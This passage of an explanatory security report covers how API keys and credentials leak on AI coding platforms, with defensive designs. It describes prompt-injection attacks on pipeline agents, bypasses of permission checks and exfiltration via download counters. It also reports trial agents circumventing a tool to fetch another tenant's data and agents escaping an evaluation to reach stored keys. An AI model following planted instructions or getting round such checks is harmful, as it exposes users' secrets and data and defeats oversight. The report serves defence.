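H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the eight characters that are c. Eight different characters give 3 bits, while two alternating characters, as in `abababab`, give 1 bit. The researchers discard a candidate if any window falls below a threshold they set between 1.2 and 1.9 bits, depending on the service. They also discard it if any four-character sequence appears more than twice.

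For a controlled test, they trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on code containing 100 keys from each of five services. On average, the method recovered 35 of each service's 100 keys from two of the models and 49 from the third. Asking for the most likely completion recovered 28, 30 and 44, so memorization accounted for most of the exposure and the more elaborate method added a few keys. Results varied widely by service. For example, the method recovered 62 Google keys from DeepSeek-Coder but only 6 OpenAI keys.

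A thief would still have to sort real keys from invented ones. When the researchers changed the prompts only slightly, about 24% of the plausible Google keys were real, compared with about 2.4% of the plausible OpenAI keys. The test also made extraction easier than usual, because the researchers had trained the models specifically on examples containing the keys. In ordinary training data, a key may appear once among billions of lines.

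Zhao and colleagues then tried three models they hadn't trained. Qwen3-27B returned two DeepSeek keys and a Google key, GPT-Codex 5.3 returned one DeepSeek key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 returned two. The researchers found all these keys on public GitHub, which suggests the models had memorized them. For ethical reasons, they didn't test whether the keys still worked.

The keys were already public, so this result doesn't show that a model can reveal a key from someone's private chat. The Cursor incident makes that more plausible, because traces that Cursor could use for training contained real credentials, but there is no evidence that a model ever reproduced one. A model is much less likely to reproduce the clinic's key, which was pasted once, than a key that dozens of public projects have copied. Stored traces are the more immediate danger, because a thief can search them directly.

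### Keys in an app's public files

The agent may also write the pasted key into the booking page. To charge a deposit, the app must send the payment provider a request that includes a key. In the safe design, the page sends the visitor's request to the app's backend, which adds the key and contacts the provider. A shorter design puts the key in the browser code and calls the provider directly from the page. For many services, both designs work in the preview, so a user who tests the app by clicking through it sees no difference.

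RedHunt Labs' *Echoes of AI Exposure* describes two ways that keys end up in the public part of sites made with app builders. Some users follow online tutorials for adding a chatbot and paste in the sample code, including the key. Others give the key to the AI, which puts it there. The model can't tell for sure from a string of characters whether it is safe to publish, and a request for only a working feature does little to prompt it to check.

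Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a broader audit of 200 live AI-written apps. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the apps had at least one. They attribute the vulnerabilities to defects in the agents' memory, objectives and knowledge. An agent whose objective is a working page could easily settle for the shorter design, because it does work. Better prompts and a harness designed for security reduced the vulnerabilities but didn't eliminate them.

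Not every key in a web page is a mistake, though. Many services issue one key for the page and another for the server:

| Service | Public key, for the page | Private key, for the server |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe (payments) | Publishable key | Secret key |
| reCAPTCHA (blocks bots) | Site key | Secret key |
| Supabase (database and backend) | Anon or publishable key | Service role or secret key |
| Firebase (database and backend) | Web API key | Service account key |

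The public Supabase and Firebase keys are safe to publish only if the database's access rules are in place. Without them, anyone can reach the data. The remedy is to add the rules rather than remove the key, because the page needs the key to work.

This distinction matters when reading the largest scan of deployed apps, in which RedHunt Labs searched about 130,000 sites from 13 app-building platforms for secrets in files that any visitor can open. It found at least one on about 26,000 sites, or one in five, and counted about 25,000 unique secrets for popular services. It also reports more than 16,000 exposed credentials for Firebase and 3,000 for Supabase, which it calls direct keys to the apps' databases, although many of them may be the public kind. Its list of other secrets includes reCAPTCHA keys and key IDs for Razorpay, a payment company, both of which are often public too.

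One in five is best read as the share of sites with something that looks like a secret. The share with a dangerous key could be much lower. If all 19,000 Firebase and Supabase credentials were public keys, and each was the only credential on its site, excluding them would leave about 7,000 sites, or 5% of the total. Some of those would have only a reCAPTCHA key or another public identifier. But the real share could be higher than 5%, because some sites have several keys and some of the Supabase keys may be powerful service role keys.

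Some of the keys were clearly dangerous because they let a stranger run requests at the owner's expense. In RedHunt Labs' filtered list, which left out Google keys and strings it could identify only by their randomness, 12% of the keys were for OpenAI and 7% were for ElevenLabs, a voice service. Google keys are harder to judge because a key for maps has the same format as one for Gemini, Google's AI model. RedHunt Labs found that more than 300 of the Google keys worked with Gemini. The physician's charges in the Antigravity case came from a single such key.

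The scan covered only what a visitor's browser can access, so it missed keys that leak through server errors, badly protected databases or the platform itself. The security company Escape.tech has also scanned apps built with AI, but secondary accounts disagree on whether its sample was 5,600 or 1,400 apps, so its totals don't give a reliable rate to compare with RedHunt Labs' one in five.

### Removing the key

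If the receptionist notices the mistake and asks the agent to take the key out of the code, this removes it only from the current version of the page. The key is still in the chat, the logs and any traces the platform has kept. Git, the system most repositories use to track changes, also keeps earlier versions of every file. Many of the further secrets Apiiro found were in places like these. Copies of a public project can also outlast the original. After developers removed hard-coded credentials from their skills, Chen and colleagues still found them in more than 50 independent copies.

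The clinic can't find and delete every copy, but it can make them all useless by canceling the key with the payment provider and creating a new one. It then has to enter the new key through the platform's secrets form, because pasting it into the chat would start the copying again. Canceling the old key doesn't undo charges a thief has already made or recover records they have already read, so the clinic should also check its payment history back to the day the receptionist pasted the key.

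## How can one customer's code reach another customer's data or the platform's keys?

Replacing the payment key protects the clinic from anyone who copied the old one, but not from the platform's other customers, who run code on the same provider's machines, or from faults in the platform itself. Four boundaries keep customers apart: the machine that runs their code, the network and cloud identity around that machine, the database that holds their records, and the platform's API, the interface through which browsers and programs request data. The failures at Hugging Face, Base44, Lovable and OpenCode described below came from faults in the platforms' own systems. Model-written code was the main cause only in two smaller cases, each involving a single app.

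### The machine

Cloud platforms often run customers' code in containers. A program in a container has its own view of files and processes, but containers on the same machine normally share one kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel handles every request to read a file or open a connection. Podala Narasimha points out that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for code to escape its container. On a shared machine, the escaped code may then reach other customers' sandboxes.

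Two common designs reduce this risk. gVisor puts a second, "user-space" kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the real kernel. It handles the container's requests, so generated code has much less direct contact with the real kernel. Programs that make many such requests run more slowly. Kata Containers runs each workload in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker who breaks that kernel is still inside the virtual machine and needs another flaw to get out.

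Neither design helps if the platform gives one customer's used sandbox to another customer. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for every session, because leftover files or planted instructions could affect the next user. Platforms may be tempted to reuse sandboxes because starting a new one takes time. Agent Sandbox, a project for the container-management system Kubernetes, reduces this delay by keeping a pool of fresh sandboxes ready.

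### The network and cloud identity

A customer's code can reach other customers' data without breaking out of its container if it can reach a powerful credential from inside. In April 2024 the cloud security company Wiz demonstrated this on Hugging Face, which also runs the models it hosts. Wiz's researchers uploaded a model in a file format that can run code when loaded. Hugging Face scanned for dangerous files in this format but still ran them, because many of its users relied on it.

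The researchers' code ran in a container on shared infrastructure and could reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which gave it the identity of the whole machine. The researchers used that identity to obtain secrets that would have let them move through the cluster, the group of machines that ran customers' models.

They also tested Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small AI apps. Running apps were well isolated, so they tried the earlier build step. The build had network access to an internal store of packaged apps, which also served other customers. Anyone with code in a build could read or overwrite those packages, and so could have put malicious code into another customer's app. A coding platform therefore has to isolate its build machines as carefully as its sandboxes.

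The researchers wrote the hostile code themselves, so neither finding involved AI-generated code. But a platform that runs generated code has the same exposure, because a customer can ask the model for a program that explores the network. Wiz recommended blocking containers from the metadata service and requiring a login even for internal stores. Podala Narasimha goes further for sandboxes that run generated code, recommending that they get no cluster credential and that network rules refuse every connection not on an approved list.

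On May 31, 2024, Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* reported an intrusion into Spaces. The company suspected that someone had read some of the secrets customers had stored for their apps. It revoked some Hugging Face access tokens found among those secrets, emailed their owners, and advised users to replace any other keys. It also removed tokens shared across whole organizations because they made it hard to trace who had done what. The disclosure doesn't give a cause, so it doesn't link the intrusion to generated code or to the flaws Wiz had described the month before. Everywan's *136 keys in one object* describes another intrusion, in July 2026, in which AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI evaluation got from one Hugging Face container to a store of 136 keys.

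### The shared database

Many services keep all their customers' records in the same tables, with a column that identifies the tenant for each row. Suppose a company sells booking software to many clinics, and the clinic from the earlier examples is number 12. A model writes this query to list a day's appointments:

```sql
SELECT patient, start_time
FROM appointments
WHERE day = '2026-12-07';
```

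The query works but returns the patients of every clinic. Adding `AND clinic_id = 12` would fix it, but every other query would need the same condition. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stochastic Deputy* that the number of places to forget this condition grows with the number of tools times the number of tables. A query without it returns too many rows and gives no error message.

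Row-level security puts the condition in the database instead. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, it looks like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE appointments ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_clinic ON appointments
USING (clinic_id = current_setting('app.clinic_id')::int);
```

After the receptionist logs in, the server sets `app.clinic_id` to 12 for that connection. The first query, unchanged, now returns only clinic 12's appointments. If the server never sets the value, the query fails instead of returning every clinic's appointments.

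This protection can fail if generated code can send its own database commands, because the code could set the value to 13 and read clinic 13's patients. Some databases can lock the value until the connection closes, but MySQL cannot, according to Baig and colleagues. The protection also fails if a server passes clinic 12's open connection to a request from clinic 13 without resetting the value. Clinic 13 then sees clinic 12's patients, even though every query is correct.

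Each table also needs its own rule. Baig and colleagues audited the database of a hotel-management service that their organization runs. In about two-fifths of the links between tables, at least one row pointed to another hotel's record, and in the worst link, 15.72% of rows did. The hotels share a guest registry, so a booking at one hotel can point to a guest record that another hotel created. A query that filters only the bookings by hotel could then return names and phone numbers from the other hotel's records.

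In app builders, the same kind of rule usually separates the users of one app, so that a patient, for example, sees only their own bookings. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that Moltbook, a social network made with AI, had a database with no row-level security. In January 2026, within three days of Moltbook's launch, the database exposed 1.5 million API tokens and 35,000 email addresses.

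The login check in a Lovable-hosted education app was backwards, so it gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked people who had logged in. Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found this and 15 other vulnerabilities in the app in February 2026. The app exposed 18,697 user records. In both cases, the fault was in an app made with AI and affected only that app's users. Such faults may be common. The Next Web cites a May 2025 study in which 170 of 1,645 sampled Lovable apps, about 10%, let anyone access personal information.

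### A missing ownership check at Base44

When someone requests a project through a platform's API, the server must check who is asking and whether that person may see the project. Programmers sometimes write the login check but forget the ownership check. Because the API serves every customer, one missing ownership check can expose all their projects.

Base44 had a related flaw in how users registered for apps. Companies could make an app private by requiring employees to use the company's login system. In July 2025, Wiz found that Base44's registration and email-verification functions didn't enforce this setting. The functions required only the app's identifier, which wasn't meant to be secret and appeared in the app's web address. An outsider could use it to create a verified account and enter the private app.

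Wiz confirmed the problem on several companies' apps, including internal chatbots and human resources tools. It reported the flaw on July 9 and verified the fix the next day. Wix, which owns Base44, found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. This was an ordinary platform flaw in one of Base44's own checks, so a customer could not have found it by reviewing the code of their generated app.

### The Lovable incident

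The facts of Lovable's 2026 incident are harder to establish because the company had once made the same information public on purpose. When Lovable launched in November 2024, users could read the code of any public project and the chat that had produced it, and could make their own copy of the project. All projects on the free plan were public, and users had to pay to make one private.

Many users, especially those who weren't programmers, thought "public" meant only that people could visit the finished app. A receptionist who wants patients to find the booking page could easily choose it for that reason. According to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026), the company withdrew the access over the course of 2025, then restored it by accident:

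| Period | Could other users read a public project's chat and code? | Did Lovable intend this? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to March 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| March 2025 to February 2, 2026 | Less and less, as Lovable closed access in stages | Yes |
| February 3 to April 20, 2026 | Yes, any Lovable user with the project's link | No |
| After the fix on April 20, 2026 | No | Yes |

Lovable accidentally exposed the chats of public projects while unifying the permissions in its backend. For the next 76 days, anyone with a free account and a public project's link could read any key pasted into its chat.

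Several researchers reported it through HackerOne, a company that receives and screens bug reports for its clients. Lovable dates the first report to February 22. HackerOne's staff closed the reports without passing them to Lovable's security team, because the guidance Lovable had given them still described visible chats as intended behavior. Lovable accepts responsibility for the outdated guidance.

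On April 20, a researcher with the handle @weezerOSINT disclosed the problem on X. According to The Stack, the researcher claimed that a free account was enough to read other customers' source code, database credentials, chats and customer data. Lovable first replied that it had not suffered a data breach. It released a fix within two hours of the public report and apologized later that day.

The two accounts differ on when the reports began. The researcher dates the first one to March 3, the source of the "48 days" in the headlines. By Lovable's date, the first warning came 57 days before the fix. Lovable's earlier date is probably right, because the company has no obvious reason to make its response look slower. The researcher may not have known about every report.

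The researcher and Lovable also differ on whether the company had already fixed part of the problem. The researcher tested two projects by the same developer. The API blocked access to one created in April 2026 but returned all the source code of an older one, which the developer had edited ten days before. The researcher concluded that Lovable had added ownership checks for new projects but not old ones. Lovable mentions no such fix in its account, but says new projects had been private by default since November 2025, which could also explain the result.

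The two accounts still differ on whether customer data was exposed. Lovable acknowledges that chats and source code were open, but maintains that private projects and Lovable Cloud, its built-in backend, were never affected. The Next Web reports that the researcher found database credentials written into the source code of exposed projects. One project, belonging to the Danish nonprofit Connected Women in AI, had a database with real people's names, job titles and payment-customer numbers. Both accounts can be true, because Lovable's own databases may have stayed closed while its API gave out code containing the credentials for a customer's database.

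The cause was an ordinary platform flaw, but the consequences were worse where generated code contained credentials. Lovable has since made all public projects private except its official templates. Two days after the fix, it was still checking which projects other users had opened, so its account doesn't include the number of people affected.

### Stored keys at OpenCode

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent, and OpenCode Console is a hosted service that lets a team share access to AI models. The team saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys in Console, which uses them to send members' requests without showing members the keys. This protects the keys from careless colleagues, but it also puts many customers' keys in one service.

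On the night of October 16, 2026, someone got into an old Console system that OpenCode was shutting down. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had connected outside providers. We can't calculate how many people that is because OpenCode gives no total for Console users. The 13 million monthly users its chief executive claims are for the whole product.

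OpenCode connected the breach to a large-scale distillation attack, in which an attacker trains one model on another's answers. Stolen keys would let the attacker collect those answers at someone else's expense. 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026) reports that one user found $400 of charges on an Anthropic account and another lost more than $1,700. Anthropic revoked all the Claude keys it suspected had leaked.

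OpenCode's notice to users doesn't explain how the intruder got in, and nothing published so far suggests that generated code was involved. Customers could have done little to prevent the breach but could have limited the bill. Poireault reports that the security firm Safeguard advises giving Console a separate key with a spending limit, instead of one that the customer's live products also use.

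### When the model chooses the tenant

When one user has access to several tenants, a model may fetch the wrong tenant's data even if the platform checks every request correctly. Suppose a manager responsible for three hotels is using an agent to work on one of them. The agent's tool commonly takes the hotel as an argument, as in `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`, and the server checks that the manager may see that hotel. The manager may see all three, so the check doesn't catch a call with the wrong hotel's ID.

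In ordinary software, the program's code determines which hotel it asks for. With an agent, the model writes the `hotel_id`, and any text in its context can influence the choice, including a note that a guest left on a booking. If a planted instruction makes the model name another of the manager's hotels, the server's check passes, because the manager does have access. Baig and colleagues write the data within an attacker's reach as

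Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for every t in E(p)

where p is the user, E(p) is the set of tenants that user may access, and Rows(t) is the data of tenant t. One successful prompt injection puts the data of all three hotels within reach, although the task needed only one.

In security, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into misusing its authority. Baig and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic deputy" because it has more authority than the current request needs, its choices can vary even when the input is the same, and it receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. The usual remedy is to make the deputy check whose authority it is using, but a model can't do this reliably with instructions and data mixed together. Testing can't make up for this, because passing any number of trials only puts an upper bound on how often the model fails.

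Their design therefore takes the choice away from the model:

1. The user logs in, and an identity service issues a signed token that lists the tenants the user may access.
2. A relay in front of the server removes any other statement of identity from the request, and the server verifies the token's signature.
3. The model calls `get_reservations(limit)`, which has no argument for the hotel.
4. A layer below the tool adds the tenant condition to the query, for every table the query uses.
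5. Before results return to the model, one shared function masks contact details and shortens dates of birth to the year.

Step 4 is strongest when the database itself applies the filter, because code that tries to avoid the filter then gets an error. The alternative is to send all queries through a single module in the application, but code that bypasses the module can read every tenant's rows. The hotel service uses the module because changing the live database needed separate approval. The module was also slower. For a user with access to 20 hotels, the test query took about 10 seconds through the module and 1.5 seconds with the filter in the database.

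To test the design, Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. An agent worked on one hotel for a user who had access to three. In the most revealing trials, the user's message gave an ordinary business reason for fetching another hotel's figures, such as a comparison between properties. The researchers judged the result from the server's log, without relying on the agent's own account:

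| How the tool worked | Trials with this request | Trials in which the tool returned another hotel's data |
|---|---|---|
| The model named the hotel, and the server checked the user's access | 41 | 26 |
| The same, plus an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data | 33 | 0 |
| The tool had no hotel argument | 56 | 0 |

In 12 of the 56 trials without a hotel argument, the agent still got another hotel's data by bypassing the tool and changing the test's unprotected record of which hotel it was working on. The live service keeps that information in the signed token, and its server rejected all seven kinds of missing, altered or invalid credential the researchers tried.

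"Leak" is a strong word for the 26 cases in the first row, because the user was allowed to see the other hotel's figures and appeared to be asking for them. But the server would have treated an attacker's request the same way, because the only information it had was that the user and the hotel were both permitted.

With the instruction in the second row, Claude Opus 5 fetched the other hotel's data in none of 18 trials, compared with all 18 without it. The other 15 trials in that row used three versions of GPT-5.6, which had also declined without the instruction. Baig and colleagues didn't try this combination on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4-mini, the models most likely to follow planted instructions. When the tool had a hotel argument, Gemini followed 27 of 36 injected commands and GPT-5.4-mini followed 18 of 36, while Claude and GPT-5.6 followed none. A platform that relies on an instruction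 would have to retest it with every change of model.

Removing the `hotel_id` argument isn't enough if the session still covers all three hotels. *The Stochastic Deputy* sets the formal goal that a user's session never returns data from outside the user's full set of tenants, and the ordinary design with a checked `hotel_id` already meets it. The test without a hotel argument did better because the session covered only the hotel the agent was working on. To get the same protection, a platform has to issue a token for one tenant at a time. A manager who wants to compare two hotels then has to select the second one outside the chat, where planted text can't trigger the switch. Tenant isolation doesn't stop the agent from misusing the data of the hotel it is working on.

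## What happens when generated code runs beside deploy credentials?

Tenant checks protect the clinic only while they remain in the app's code, and anyone who can publish a new version can remove them. Many software projects give that ability to a build pipeline, an automated series of steps that turns source code into a running app. The same pipeline runs code that the model wrote or chose, often before anyone has read it.

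### How a build pipeline works

A pipeline starts when something happens in the repository, such as a commit, a pull request or a new bug report. GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, then follows a workflow file that lists the steps and carries them out on a temporary machine called a runner. For the clinic's booking page, a simple workflow would do this:

1. Copy the repository onto the runner.
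2. Install the packages the app needs, such as the calendar library.
3. Run the tests.
4. Build the artifact, the finished set of files that browsers and the server will run.
5. Send the artifact to the hosting service, which puts it online.

The pipeline runs without anyone there to type a password, so it needs its own credential for every system it changes. A repository token lets it comment on pull requests or push code. A package-publishing token lets it release software through a registry such as npm, and a cloud key lets it replace the running app or change the servers behind it.

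Only step 5 needs permission to publish, but steps 2 to 4 all execute code from the project. Packages can run install scripts, tests are programs that the model usually writes, and a build tool's settings file is often a program too. If the workflow gives the deploy token to the whole job, any of this code can read it. Giving the token only to step 5 is safer but not enough, because code from an earlier step can alter a file that step 5 runs on the same machine.

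Tenable (2026) found a way to run code through Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the agent inside a pipeline. When a project member invoked the agent on a pull request, the Action copied the proposed files onto the runner. One of those files could name helper programs for the agent, and the Action started them without asking for approval. A stranger's pull request could therefore run commands with access to every secret in the workflow, without manipulating the model. Anthropic has fixed the flaw, which Tenable reported in February 2026.

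### Three agents and one bug report

Agents in pipelines also sort bug reports, write tests and update documentation. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub opened its own tool for these tasks to every repository on its site on October 28. An agent that sorts bug reports has to read what strangers write, and the pipeline may start it without anyone's approval.

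Elad Meged of the security company Novee, who found the Gemini CLI and download-counter leaks described earlier, tested what a stranger could do with such an agent. He presented the full attacks in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference. He had attacked the vendors' own repositories with the default settings, so the vendors couldn't blame a customer's configuration, as Expert Insights points out. Each attack began with a GitHub issue:

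| Agent | Who could start the attack | Credentials within reach | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Someone who opened an issue and tagged Claude | The repository token, an Anthropic API key and every other secret in the workflow | Anthropic issued three patches over about three months |
| Gemini CLI | Any GitHub user, because each new issue started the agent | The pipeline's secrets, with write access to the code | Google changed how the agent decides what to trust when no person is present |
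| Codex | Someone who opened an issue | The GitHub token for labeling issues | OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the repository |

Anthropic's Action put each command through 23 checks. Meged found an option of a permitted Git command that passed the checks as harmless text, although Git treats it as the name of a program to run. Anthropic then removed most command-line access. Some file-reading commands still needed no approval, and one was missing from the list that confined them to the project's folder. The agent could use that command to read secrets, which a reporting feature then published in the run's summary. Anthropic at first replied that this file access was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it designs the product to resist, but later closed the leak through the reporting feature.

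Meged used the remaining option, the download counters. He set up 64 public pages, one for each character a key might contain, so each download revealed a whole character instead of a single bit. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, lists a fix in version 2.1.163 of Claude Code. A June 23 assessment in the entry lists no exploitation.

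The Gemini CLI attack could have done the most damage. More than 100,000 GitHub users have starred, or bookmarked, the tool's repository, and many other installations depend on its code.

OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice, first to classify a stranger's issue and then to apply a label, and only the second run had the GitHub token. An ordinary program checked the classification between the runs. But both runs used the same folder, and Codex takes instructions from a file there called `AGENTS.md`. The attacker could get the first run to write that file, and the second run then followed its instructions. The check still passed because the classification was valid. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI now documents the file as untrusted input, but that other projects with several agent runs in one workflow may still be vulnerable.

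The vendors have patched all the flaws Meged reported, but other researchers keep finding similar ones. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Action could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent read untrusted issues. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of the Action didn't check whether a person or a program had triggered it. Aikido had earlier described the same pattern in four agent integrations, including those for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, the researcher RyotaK reported about fifty ways around Claude Code's permission and command controls. Given that many bypasses, a project should assume that a stranger's text can make the agent run any command, and choose the runner's credentials accordingly.

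### Why a stolen deploy credential is worse than a stolen service key

A thief can use the clinic's payment key only until the clinic cancels it. The deploy token gives indirect access to the clinic's other two secrets and also lets a thief change the booking page. The altered page could copy patients' card numbers, which the payment key may not reveal, as they are typed. Every patient who opened the page would get the altered version from the clinic's real address.

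Canceling the token stops the thief from publishing again but leaves the bad version online until the clinic replaces it. For software that people install, a clean new release may not be enough, as with the back door from Cursor's marketplace.

trackr.live reports that in February 2026 an attacker compromised a workflow that used Anthropic's Action, stole the npm publishing token for Cline, a coding agent, and released a version of Cline with an unauthorized AI agent inside. A malicious release is easier to notice than a copied key, but this one stayed available for about eight hours.

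Attackers can also use stolen developer credentials to compromise workflows and steal more secrets. Smith (2026), in *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point*, describes two separate campaigns, Gheist and Testmetest, in which attackers did this. They don't need prompt injection, because someone who can edit a workflow file can add a step that sends out any secrets the workflow holds.

### Separate jobs for building and deploying

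Since only the last step has to publish, a project can move that step to another machine:

1. The build job copies the repository, installs packages, runs the tests and builds the artifact. It can read the repository but holds no other credential.
2. It saves the artifact with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files.
3. The deploy job starts on a fresh machine. It installs no packages and runs nothing from the repository or the artifact.
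4. It checks the hash and uses the deploy token to publish the artifact.

A hostile test can now search the whole build machine without finding the deploy token. GitHub's Agentic Workflows uses a similar split. The agent has read-only access by default, and separate jobs with limited permissions make the changes. But InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so a project's own settings can remove them.

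Some builds need a secret, such as a token for downloading private packages. If that token can only read packages, a thief can copy the company's code but can't release anything.

The largest remaining gap is that hostile code in the build job can add itself to the artifact before the job computes the hash. The hash only detects changes made after that point, so it still matches, and the deploy job publishes the hostile version.

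The build job also must not be able to change what the deploy job runs. OpenAI's workflow had two stages with different permissions, but the shared folder let the less privileged stage control the more privileged one. A shared package cache creates the same risk if the deploy job runs anything from it. The workflow file needs protection too, because an agent that can edit it can move the deploy token back into the build job.

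### Short-lived tokens for an identified job

The deploy job still needs a credential, and a token that sits in the project's settings for years gives thieves plenty of time. OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service vouch for an identity to another, can replace it with a token that the job gets only when it runs:

1. The deploy job asks GitHub for a signed statement of its identity, which names the repository, the workflow and usually the branch.
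2. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks the signature and compares the details with a rule the customer has set, for example that only the main branch of the booking repository may deploy.
4. If they match, the provider returns an access token that expires soon, often within an hour.

The project no longer stores a long-lived cloud key. The token also expires before the slowest leaks, such as the one-bit-a-minute channel described earlier, can reveal all of it.

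A single ordinary web request can still send out the whole token, and hostile code inside the job can use the token without sending it anywhere. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes such an attack on Google's Action for Gemini CLI. The researchers started with a prompt injection in a public GitHub issue. They combined a leaked file of OpenID Connect credentials with a flaw in the agent's list of permitted tools to gain Editor access to a Google Cloud project, a role that can change most of what the project contains.

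Short-lived identity therefore works best together with the split. If only the deploy job can request the token, neither the agent nor the project's tests run where the token is. The customer's rule also has to be narrow, because a rule that accepts any branch of the repository would accept one the agent had just created. The role behind the token should allow only what a deployment requires, which for the clinic means replacing one site.

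### Tokens limited to one repository or branch

A token can also cover too many repositories. Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows in which a stranger posted an issue in an organization's public repository and got the agent to fetch data from the organization's private ones. Limiting the agent's token to the public repository would have prevented the agent from reading the private ones. Making the token read-only would not have helped, since the attacker only wanted to read data.

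The owner of a fine-grained GitHub token selects which repositories it can access and what it may do in each. Dodds (2026), in *AI agent GitHub access without handing over your token*, sets one up for an agent that reads code, opens pull requests and checks test results. Some platforms instead connect the repository when the sandbox starts, so the agent handles no token. Branch limits usually come from repository rules, which can stop a token from pushing to the main branch even if it can push to other branches.

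Limiting access to one repository protects the clinic less, because it may have only one. Many hosting services also publish the main branch automatically when it changes. With that setting, permission to push to the main branch works as a deploy credential, so the agent should be able to push only to other branches.

### Human approval before release

The last of these measures is to pause the pipeline after the build until a person approves the release. GitHub can withhold the deploy job's secrets until then, so an agent hijacked by prompt injection can't publish anything by itself. The approval should apply to one artifact, identified by its hash, because otherwise someone could replace the files between the approval and the release.

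Approval helps only if every release must go through the pipeline. A thief with a long-lived npm token can publish from any computer without approval. Short-lived identity credentials prevent this if the project also deletes its old tokens and the registry accepts releases only from the approved workflow.

It's harder for a reviewer to recognize a bad release. Reviewers usually read the source code changes, but hostile code may arrive inside a package or appear only during the build. If two builds should produce identical files, a second build on a clean machine can expose some tampering, but not a hostile package that both builds include. People also stop reading carefully when they have to approve many releases, and an agent can produce far more changes in a day than a person can review.

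### The clinic's deploy token

We can't expect the receptionist to design a pipeline, so the app builder would have to provide this split by default. The agent would work on a separate branch, with a test payment key and no deploy token. The build job would have no live secrets either. When the receptionist approves a version, a deploy job that the agent can't edit would get a token that lasts a few minutes and only allows the job to replace the clinic's site.

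Suppose the calendar library contains malicious code this time. Its install script searches the build machine but finds no deploy credentials, so the thief can't publish new versions of the page at will. The script then adds a few lines to the booking page's backend code. The receptionist drags an appointment to a new time in the preview, sees that it works and approves the release, which includes the added lines.

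The deploy job publishes exactly the artifact the receptionist approved, and the deploy token never leaks. But the hosting service gives the new backend code the live payment key as an environment variable, and the lines added to the library can read it.

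## How can code use a secret that the model never sees?

If a sandbox gives generated code a real key, any code that runs there can read it, as in the clinic's live app. Platforms have several ways to let code charge a deposit or push a branch without showing the key to the model. These range from only stopping the model from opening a file to keeping anything worth stealing out of the sandbox.

### Ignore files and redaction

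An ignore file, such as `.cursorignore` for Cursor or `.geminiignore` for Gemini CLI, lists files that a coding agent should not open. Developers often include `.env` in it. According to Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, this only keeps the agent from opening the file on its own initiative while it explores the project. It doesn't protect a key that reaches the model another way. Some developers write a key into the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every request, because the model has to supply the key whenever it calls a tool. Others write a Slack token into a skill's instructions. In both cases the model has the key before it opens any file.

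The `.env` file also stays on the sandbox's disk. A test that the model writes can load it, as the app does, and if the test prints its settings, the secret enters the model's context. Codex's command-line version has a setting that controls which environment variables its commands inherit, but Vaughan (2026) points out in *Codex CLI Secrets Defence* that this setting doesn't stop Codex from opening `.env` as an ordinary text file.

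Redaction lets the code use the secret but removes its value from the text that goes back to the model. Cursor's Runtime Secrets work this way. Akeyless, which sells secret storage, removes the values it has injected from a command's output before Codex receives it, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Augment Code exports every secret as a shell variable when a cloud machine starts and strips the values from its logs, according to *Managing Secrets* in its documentation.

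A redaction filter that searches the output for a key's exact value will miss the key if it is written backwards or split across two lines. Forgotten debugging code rarely prints a key in these ways, so the filter should catch most accidental leaks. An attacker who controls the code can easily disguise the key this way, or can send it straight to a server without printing it.

### Naming a variable

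Most code refers to a key by the name of an environment variable. To test a deposit, the clinic's agent might write this:

```python
key = os.environ["STRIPE_SECRET_KEY"]
response = requests.post(DEPOSITS_URL, headers={"Authorization": f"Bearer {key}"}, data=deposit)
```

The model wrote both lines, and its context contains only the variable's name. The value appears when Python runs the first line. Now suppose the payment provider returns an error. A programmer would want to know whether the key had loaded at all, and the model may do what many programmers do:

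```python
print(key)
```

The output goes back to the model, so the key is in its context. This can happen without an attacker, as it did with the leaky agent skills described earlier.

Many platforms still rely on this design. Warp sets secrets as environment variables for each run of its cloud agents. Nobody can retrieve a value from Warp's store once it is saved, but the agent and every program it starts can read the value during the run. The store therefore protects a key from colleagues who browse the settings, but not from generated code. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, encrypts its stored secrets but exposes them to the sandbox in the same way. Kiro's *Environment Variables* warns that the agent may exfiltrate these secrets through code changes.

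Claude Code's cloud sessions have no secrets store. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* advises customers not to put keys in the environment variables, because any command Claude runs can read them. Anyone else who uses the same environment can read them too.

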